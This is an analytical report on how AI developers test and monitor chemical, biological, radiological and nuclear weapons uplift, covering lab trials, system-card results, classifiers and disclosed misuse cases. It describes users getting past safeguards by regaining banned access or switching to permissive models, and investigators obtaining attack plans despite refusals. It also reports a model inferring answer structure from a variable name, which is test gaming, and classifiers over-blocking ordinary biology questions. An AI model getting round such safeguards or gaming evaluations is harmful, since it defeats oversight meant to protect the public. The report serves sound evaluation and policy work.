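Some companies have begun their own laboratory trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company is in the early stages of such trials for its more capable models. It reports only a small planning exercise for Beam, in which novices had five hours to work with either Beam or another AI model, Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Because both groups had AI, the exercise tested whether Beam adds to the risk from existing models, not how much AI helps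 compared with the internet.

Trials are slow, but they may not be unusually expensive. Active Site's cost $1.9 million, which METR's account compares with $2.9 million for one well-known set of computer tests in biology. Staffing was the larger obstacle, since four people had to work on the trial full-time for more than a year. The account recommends running trials about every six months to check the quicker computer tests that companies can run on each new model. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes shared libraries of standard tasks, which could save each team from designing a trial from scratch.

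This schedule works only if companies can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do for copies people have already downloaded. Developers of downloadable models therefore have a stronger reason to wait for laboratory evidence before releasing them, or to assume the model will help more than the last trial found.

### What carries over to the other domains

A laboratory trial in chemistry would be possible in principle, because universities teach practical chemistry to beginners every year. The contractor Signature Science (2026) says it designs tests of how much AI helps with biological and chemical laboratory work. But no results from a chemical trial comparable with Active Site's appear to be public, and the hands-on studies listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* are all biological.

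Safety is probably one reason. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a trial must not use hazardous materials or allow any likely mistake to create a hazard. They exclude procedures in which harmless ingredients could become dangerous if combined. This rule leaves many options in biology, where researchers can choose harmless materials that require similar skills. It is more restrictive in chemistry, where a beginner's mistake may cause immediate injury.

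The biology results are a poor substitute for a chemistry trial. Danzig's view of Aum Shinrikyo suggests that written instructions are more useful to chemists than to biologists. If so, AI could help more with practical chemistry than it helped with biology in Active Site's trial. But instructions for ordinary chemistry are already widely available, so AI might add less. A chemistry trial also wouldn't show whether someone could get controlled precursors, because its organisers would have to replace them with harmless supplies.

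Comparable trials are even less likely for nuclear weapons. Researchers couldn't give novices fissile material, and a trial with harmless substitutes wouldn't test the main obstacle for a terrorist group, which is getting that material.

No responsible ethics board would let untrained volunteers work with dangerous radiological sources. A trial with non-radioactive substitutes would leave out much of the danger and difficulty of handling a real source, as well as the problem of obtaining one. A laboratory trial would also be poorly suited to radiological weapons because a lack of hands-on skill doesn't seem to be what has prevented most radiological attacks.

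Biology is therefore the only domain in which researchers can currently compare how much AI helps with written tasks and how much it helps with practical work. In the four-domain study of attack planning, the model most clearly improved radiological plans, but no trial is likely to show whether that benefit would hold in practice. AI helped novices less in the biology laboratory than on a computer, but that may be a poor reason for a company to discount the radiological result, because hands-on skill matters most in biology and may matter much less in a radiological attack.

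## What company tests and risk reports cover in each domain

Laboratory trials take too long to run on every new model, so companies rely mainly on quicker tests when they decide whether to release one. They publish the results in system cards. Anthropic also plans to issue a risk report every three to six months, covering the abilities of all its models and the safeguards it has in place.

Most of this testing concerns biology. The table counts the tests used to judge weapons risk in two system cards from September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

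| Company and domain | Question sets and computer tasks | Expert review | Human trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological | 5 | Specialists and non-experts | One planning exercise, in which every team had the model |
| Anthropic, chemical | 0 | Three specialists | None reported separately |
| Anthropic, radiological and nuclear | 0 | None | None |
| OpenAI, biological | 8, plus 2 it is retiring | Outside testing by SecureBio | Earlier laboratory studies |
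| OpenAI, chemical | 0 | None reported separately | None reported separately |
| OpenAI, radiological and nuclear | 0 | None | None |

Neither company reported testing for radiological or nuclear weapons ability. That matches their voluntary thresholds, which cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also uses the card to report on its legal compliance framework, which covers all four domains, but readers can't tell from the card how the company assesses radiological and nuclear risks. Amazon's attack-planning trial is still unusual because it tested all four domains.

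Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists CBRN as one of four risk domains, alongside cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. It describes the CBRN domain as one of "information risks", which suits biology and chemistry better than nuclear weapons, where information is not the main obstacle. Google sets only one critical level for all of CBRN, so when it concludes that a model is below that level, readers don't learn whether the model came closest in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse.

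### Few separate tests for chemistry

Anthropic reports some chemical results separately, but they come from three chemists. It asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate the model's help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and a 4 meant it offered rare insight that only a few world-leading experts could provide. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on this scale, and the third gave it a 0.

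The biologists' median score was 2, lower than the chemists' median. But with only three chemists, that comparison means very little. One of them disagreed completely with the other two, and Anthropic included no chemical question set or computer task in this part of the card that might have helped explain why.

Anthropic tests organic chemistry as a general ability elsewhere in the system card, and reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life-science benchmarks, including organic chemistry. Skill at ordinary chemistry isn't evidence that a model can help with a weapon. But Anthropic already treats some harmless biological tasks as early indicators of risk, and it could look for similar chemical tasks.

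The same imbalance appeared earlier, in Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. That card has about a page on chemical tests and safeguards, followed by roughly eight pages of biological results, including two trials with human participants.

OpenAI reports no separate chemical score because it uses biological tests as indicators for both biology and chemistry. Its rating for GPT-6 Astra therefore assumes that the biological results also indicate chemical capability.

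### Why nuclear testing needs governments

A company can hire biologists to write and mark a biology test, since most of the relevant science is published. But much of the knowledge needed to design a nuclear weapon is classified, so someone with access to it has to judge a model's answers. Company staff without security clearances can't hold the correct answers, and they may not recognise a secret that the model has pieced together from public facts.

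In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had been evaluating Anthropic's models under a partnership that began in February 2024. To protect sensitive information, the NNSA shared only high-level results and guidance with Anthropic, which didn't publish them.

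A blank row in the table therefore doesn't prove that nobody has tested the models, but it leaves outsiders unable to compare the nuclear risk of two models or check whether it is rising. Anthropic may not know much more, because a summary result shows little about which ability caused concern.

Anthropic and the NNSA also built a classifier to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power, medicine or policy. The agency supplied warning signs to look for, so Anthropic did not need to see the secrets behind them. In preliminary tests the classifier was right 96 per cent of the time. When Anthropic announced it in August 2025, it was already running on some of Claude's traffic.

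A classifier can block suspicious requests whether or not the model could give useful answers to them, so its accuracy doesn't help determine whether the model provides uplift. It does provide some protection while that question is open, which makes it a sensible use of government help when a company can't measure the risk itself.

For radiological weapons, secrecy is a much weaker reason for companies not to run their own tests. Amazon and Nemesys recruited experts to grade radiological plans, and this was the domain where they found uplift. Other companies could run similar tests without waiting for a classified programme.

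### How OpenAI tests for its two thresholds

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as having reached its High threshold, which concerns helping novices with known weapons. OpenAI believes one of the main bottlenecks is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It runs four question-based tests of this kind of knowledge.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
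|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with some images | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Troubleshooting published procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

The model crossed three of the four thresholds, but the result in the third row depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. The two scores imply that, of the test's 60 questions, the model answered 38 correctly, got 6 wrong, and refused or gave a deliberately incomplete answer to the other 16. OpenAI counts all 16 as correct to get a cautious upper limit. SecureBio, which tested the model separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give about 86 per cent here, still above the threshold. If refusals counted as wrong, the model would fall well short of it.

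This makes comparisons between models difficult. GPT-6 Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI thinks most of the very large jumps in the model's adjusted scores come from the increase in refusals rather than from greater ability. In SecureBio's own results, the model set a record on one virology test, roughly matched the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on another and did worse on a third.

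OpenAI is also considering retiring two of the three tests that the model passed, because models may now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Active Site's trial suggests that good scores don't mean a novice could use the model's advice in the laboratory. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion, and calls the High rating precautionary.

OpenAI's Critical threshold includes helping experts with novel weapons. OpenAI names creative ideas and the design of new pathogens as two bottlenecks for this threshold. GPT-6 Astra fell short on all four current tests. In each test, the model must predict the results of unpublished experiments, which reduces the chance that it saw the answers in training. But prediction is only part of design, and none of the tests directly measures whether the model has good ideas of its own.

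OpenAI admits that it is hard to say what score should count as dangerous on most of these tests. It set three of the thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and expects to revise its methods as it learns more. It is also dropping two older tests. In one, some early versions of the model inferred from the name of a computer variable that each question had a single right answer. In the other, a second AI model graded the answers, so a high score might have meant only that GPT-6 Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

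### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1

In the summary of its card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. But in the detailed section, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold, and that it treats its recent models as if they do.

The scores support that caution. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a set of virology questions with images it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. It did poorly on a third test, which Anthropic plans to drop because it doubts that the results are good evidence of what would work in a laboratory. Since Anthropic already applies its CB-1 protections, deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold would change little.

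The CB-2 decision is harder because it depends on whether the model can replace rare experts. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that it can't.

In one exercise, however, five biologists worked in separate teams with people skilled in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

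That is a substantial finding for a threshold about replacing experts, but it doesn't meet CB-2. The specialists weren't among the world's few leading figures, the task was to defend against a disease rather than create one, and there were only five teams. Everyone worked with the model, so the exercise can't show how large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it.

The model also did well on two computer tasks that Anthropic uses to look for early signs of CB-2 ability. In one, it had to analyse and design genetic sequences, as had 57 people from the top of the American job market. On average the model beat at least three-quarters of them, and on one of its eight attempts it made better predictions than the best person. Anthropic calls such tests necessary but not sufficient, because a short, well-defined task leaves out most of what a weapons project would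 involve.

The reviewers' account of the model's weaknesses decided the matter. The model rarely produced original ideas, and it tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. It accepted users' weak framing of problems, gave overly optimistic plans and sometimes misreported published findings. Some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew the subject often caught these errors, while others carried them into the next stage of their work.

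If a team needs an expert to find the model's mistakes, the model hasn't replaced the expert. This is a good argument, and it fits what happened to the novices in Active Site's laboratory. It is weaker for the well-resourced team Anthropic has in mind, whose recent PhD graduates might catch many of the errors themselves.

Anthropic says another weakness in its evidence modestly lowers its confidence. Most of the reviewers used an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide what it could do. Anthropic suspects that this version had the same faults more severely, so the finished model could be somewhat more useful than the one the reviewers judged.

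The revised wording of CB-2 probably matters as much as any of these results. In the card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and called its CB-2 judgement much less clear than before. Mythos 5 might not have met the old threshold either, because of the scale of harm that threshold required. But under the new wording, a model can provide the "significant" help that the old wording described and still fall below the threshold. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

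### What outside reviewers questioned

Outside reviewers have mostly accepted the CB-2 conclusion but criticised the evidence for it. According to one commentary, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the people who tested the model generally agreed that it is not equal to a world-leading expert. Other reviewers objected that the decision depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. They also thought that Anthropic might have underestimated the model on the genetic-sequence task by limiting how much computing it could use. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources.

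Their most serious complaint was about independence. The evaluator METR examined Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research, but Anthropic reported no comparable outside verdict on chemical and biological risk. Outside organisations helped design and grade some of the tests, but that isn't the same as letting someone see all the evidence and reach a separate conclusion, which is especially valuable when the decision depends on expert opinion.

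Anthropic reached the same CB-2 conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's main biological findings. In two new planning exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

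The model evidently saves people a lot of time but doesn't make their plans much more workable, and speed counts for little under CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't cross the threshold but asks what result would have convinced Anthropic that it did. He doubts that this method would detect a sudden improvement in advance. Mythos 5.1 passed some of the benchmarks Anthropic sets for its computer tasks, but Anthropic doesn't treat those benchmarks as decisive. It treats the expert reviews as decisive but hasn't published a score on them that would change its conclusion.

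*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard introduced earlier, is meant to close this type of gap. Under STREAM, a company should explain what each test measures, how it ran the test and how the result affected its decision. The September cards are fairly informative on the first two points, usually giving expert scores for comparison and describing how the companies handled refusals. They are less informative about how results affected decisions. OpenAI gives a threshold for each test but no rule for how many a model must cross, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it weighs a strong computer result against a poor review.

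STREAM itself covers only chemical and biological tests. A company could follow it perfectly and publish nothing about the other two domains.

### How a safeguard failure changed the risk rating

Anthropic's risk reports consider both what a model can do and how well the company controls access to it. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, although the company thought its models were less able to help with those. The higher rating for novel weapons makes sense because Anthropic had strong safeguards against help with known weapons, but relied mainly on continued monitoring of its models' capabilities to address novel ones.

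Anthropic later found that one of those safeguards, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, had not been running on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and many worked for outside vendors whose screening couldn't have stopped even the relatively unskilled attackers in CB-1. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logs that would have flagged suspicious conversations for review.

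Anthropic used another of its models to search the conversations for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a small sample of the others and found no clear misuse, though a handful might have had both harmless and harmful uses. The Next Web describes the search as looking for biological content, so its results offer less reassurance about chemistry.

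In its August report, Anthropic raised its February risk rating for the period from very low to low. It thought the gap itself was very unlikely to have caused harm, but concluded that it might have other such problems it didn't know about. In September, Anthropic still rated the risk from known weapons as low but not negligible.

No test of the model could have revealed this problem, because the model's abilities hadn't changed. The rating had depended on a mistaken belief about who could use the model without filters. Anthropic also rates chemical and biological weapons together, so readers can't tell whether it thinks the gap mattered equally for both.

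### The cost of blocking too much

Safeguards can also fail by blocking harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that it believed Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon, and that it didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

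The classifier had been diverting biology questions to a weaker model, which affected people asking about laboratory results, symptoms or schoolwork, and doctors who wanted help with clinical tasks. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology questions diverted by about 85 per cent.

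That figure suggests that most of the original blocking was unnecessary, at least by Anthropic's revised standard. It doesn't show whether the new classifier misses dangerous requests more often than the old one did. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research questions, but gives no figures. If a company reported both false alarms and missed dangerous requests, outsiders could judge how much detection it had given up to reduce false alarms.

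Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology or drug development. The block on toxicology also affects chemists. Legitimate work in these fields can look much like weapons work. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the organism that causes the disease, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from research on snake venom. A classifier given only the request may be unable to reliably distinguish such work from an attempt to cause harm.

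Anthropic also checks users through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets approved professionals use its models with fewer biological restrictions. This should reduce the burden on researchers, provided that Anthropic can vet them properly. Vetting can easily go wrong when a company leaves it to others, as happened with the contractor platforms.

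## What observed misuse shows about each domain

Company tests measure what a model could do for an attacker, but not whether anyone is trying to use it that way. Companies can learn something about attempted misuse by monitoring their customers. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

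Anthropic sorts the activity into seven areas: biological misuse, conventional weapons development, cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, and distillation (training one model to copy another's abilities). None covers chemical, radiological or nuclear misuse. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons.

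### The five biological cases

Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and biological agents involved. It describes the people as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

| Case | Who the users appeared to be | How Anthropic found them | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dozens of life scientists using an unauthorised platform, many of them virologists with civilian or military links | A classifier blocked a request, and staff investigated further | Banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that hid users' locations, and informed other AI companies and governments |
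| 2 | A researcher with credible institutional backing | Not stated | Banned the user |
| 3 | A customer of an unauthorised reseller, writing for a state-linked laboratory | Not stated, but logins led back to a banned network of accounts | Banned the account |
| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Not stated | Banned the account for evading regional restrictions |
| 5 | A researcher in a national research programme | Not stated | Banned the user for the same reason |

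In the last two cases, Anthropic banned the users because of their location rather than their biology work. Someone doing the same work in a country that Anthropic serves would not have broken that rule and might still be using the model.

None of the five cases involved an obvious novice or a terrorist group. The users already had scientific training, and several appeared to have access to laboratories, so they had much of what Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked. Neither the published laboratory trials nor Anthropic's CB-1 threshold addresses people like these. CB-2 comes closer to their situation, but Anthropic reports no evidence of a model replacing world-leading specialists.

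The help ranged from organising documents to what Anthropic calls "true research assistance and acceleration". In case 2, classifiers kept the researcher from using stronger models for this work, and Anthropic judged the uplift from the weaker ones to be limited and mainly clerical. That estimate is plausible, but Anthropic could see only the researcher's conversations, not how the work would have gone without the models' help. None of the five cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

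The safeguards let most or all of the work through in three of the five cases, although ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) could easily give readers the impression that they stopped all of it. Anthropic says letting this work through was partly by design, because its classifiers are meant to keep known weapons of catastrophic potential away from novices. Bans also had limited effect. The operator of the platform in case 1 regained access within days, and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

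In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity director David Stiefel welcomes the disclosure as rare real-world evidence and warns against dismissing it or overreacting. He also says there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. That is fair for the cyberattacks, but for biology it goes further than Anthropic does, since research that could help a weapons programme could also help to make a vaccine.

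### Toxins and the missing chemical cases

Two of the five biological cases concerned toxins, which fall under both the biological and chemical weapons treaties, so another company could have classified similar cases as chemical. The lack of a chemical category therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic saw nothing relevant to chemical weapons.

Governments and journalists face the same labelling problem. In May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency charged a Hyderabad doctor and two other men over an alleged plot to poison people with ricin. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) treats it as a biological case, while NE Herald notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lists ricin among its most strictly controlled chemicals. ThePrint reports the agency's claim that the doctor turned his home into a secret laboratory. These accounts emphasise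 guidance from foreign handlers rather than from AI.

No public court case appears to document the use of AI in a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terror plot. The nearest chemical example is a civil suit in which a man alleges that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife detailed help with a plan to poison him (PowerTalk 1460, *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him*, 2026). If the allegation is true, OpenAI's safeguards failed seriously, but the case still falls far below any company's CBRN threshold. The POICN database would also exclude it as a purely criminal case.

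The best-documented terrorism case involves explosives. Indian investigators allege in a charge sheet that a man accused over the November 2025 car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort learned about bomb-making from ChatGPT and YouTube, as reported in Kerala Kaumudi's *'Took lessons from ChatGPT and YouTube'* (2026). According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), the misuse contributed directly to the attack. But the charge sheet is an allegation, and because the man allegedly used YouTube too, it is hard to tell what ChatGPT added.

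### What the conventional weapons cases suggest

Anthropic describes six conventional weapons cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to write software or technical documents for weapons such as guided rockets and drones. The other two involved buying goods and gathering intelligence.

The people developing weapons already had relevant expertise and access to the hardware, and AI supplied some of the engineering labour they lacked. This is consistent with the bottleneck argument that advice helps a group more once it has got past the scarcest step. Even so, when the group in Yemen test-fired a rocket, the test apparently failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

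One of the Russian cases is more relevant to nuclear and chemical weapons, although it involved neither. A procurement manager used Claude to help get goods for Russian government and defence customers despite European trade controls. Anthropic says this activity is particularly hard to spot because each request looks like ordinary business. If material is the main obstacle to a weapon, a model might help most with procurement, and a classifier trained to recognise weapons science could miss it. A company could then report no nuclear misuse because nobody had asked its model a suspicious question about nuclear physics.

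### A category shapes its own evidence

Companies find more misuse in areas where they have classifiers, investigators and a defined category for it. Anthropic reports that it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search covered only those institutions, it can't show how often lone extremists seek similar help or whether scientists in friendly countries do equally worrying work.

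The search of unfiltered contractor conversations described earlier was similarly limited because it looked for biological content. Anthropic has now added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. If it reports more such cases next year, the increase may come from better detection rather than more misuse.

Comparing the number of disclosed cases in each domain reveals very little about where the danger is greatest, because nobody outside the companies knows the real detection rates. Suppose three people tried to misuse a model for chemical weapons, and the company had a one-in-five chance of detecting each of them. The chance of detecting none would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, so zero would be the most likely count even though the misuse was real. If the company had a four-in-five chance of detecting each of three similar biological cases, it would miss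 all three less than 1 per cent of the time.

Commercial and political interests also affect where companies look. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that AI companies see the government as both a customer and a regulator, and often emphasise competition between states, so violence by smaller groups gets less study. Another commentary, in Breaking Defense (2026), urges the companies to give conventional threats about as much weight as CBRN ones. An essay in TIME argues that pandemic viruses are a poor proxy for chemical weapons in testing because the technical steps are different. The same applies to monitoring, since investigators who can recognise worrying virology may not recognise worrying chemistry.

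### Misuse that companies can't see

People can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, so there is no central record of how they are used. The developer can't count dangerous requests or ban the people who make them. Misuse may also move to these models as companies strengthen the safeguards on their own services. If it does, reported cases could fall even though misuse hasn't.

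Some of the people in Anthropic's cases were already using other tools. One Chinese developer of military software ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. The group in Yemen had built simulation software that would keep working without Claude. No single company could see all of this activity.

Monitoring of closed models can have gaps too. The platform in case 1 reached Claude through a service that promised not to retain users' conversations. The lapse in monitoring on Anthropic's contractor platforms overlapped with the first months covered by the company's misuse report.

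Interviews can reveal some of what company records miss. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes conversations with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. Former members may misremember or exaggerate, but their accounts don't depend on a company having recognised the activity at the time, and they can cover every model a group used.

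Extremists may also have little interest in CBRN weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that they will use AI opportunistically, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and lists propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. If that is right, the lack of known CBRN plots involving AI may be due more to what attackers want than to how well safeguards work.

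### What a blocked request shows

A block shows only that a classifier flagged a request as dangerous, not that the user meant harm, had the necessary materials or could have acted on the answer. In Anthropic's search of contractor conversations, nearly all the high-risk flags came from its own teams or from people testing its safeguards. A company's total number of blocked requests would mostly show how often its filters were triggered.

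A blocked request doesn't show that the user gave up. In GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), US government investigators triggered the safeguards on four leading chatbots but still obtained plans for attacks with conventional weapons.

The harm prevented by refusing a request also differs by domain. Refusing to help a group with no fissile material design a bomb prevents very little, because the group couldn't have built one anyway. A refusal might prevent a good deal more when the user is a trained virologist with a well-equipped laboratory. A single CBRN total would hide this difference. Companies could make their figures more useful by reporting each domain separately, along with the users' apparent expertise and how the company found them.

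### Predicting the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine predictions about what such an attack will look like. It covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, but not radiological or nuclear ones.

In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper explained one of the forecasts, which is that a major attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. A major attack here means one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Casper applies the forecast to both chemical and biological attacks, so an attack of either kind could support it without showing which obstacle AI had helped someone overcome.

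The forecast would fail if the attackers had relied on a closed model with strong safeguards. But almost any safeguards would look poor after a successful attack, so a fair test would need independent reviewers to rate the leading models' safeguards beforehand. Investigators would also have to establish that AI made a real difference, since an attacker who used a chatbot only to translate a message would be a weak example of an AI-enabled attack. This may be hardest if the attacker used an open-weight model, because there may be no record of the conversations.

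A forecast that separated the domains would be more informative. Chemical attacks and attempts have been far more common than biological ones, so the first major attack is more likely to be chemical judging by the historical record, although few past attacks of either kind would have met Casper's definition of a major one. If the first major attack were biological and came from people without laboratory training, that would be strong evidence that AI had lowered the skill barrier. A chemical attack using common industrial materials would be much weaker evidence, because groups carried out such attacks before they had AI.
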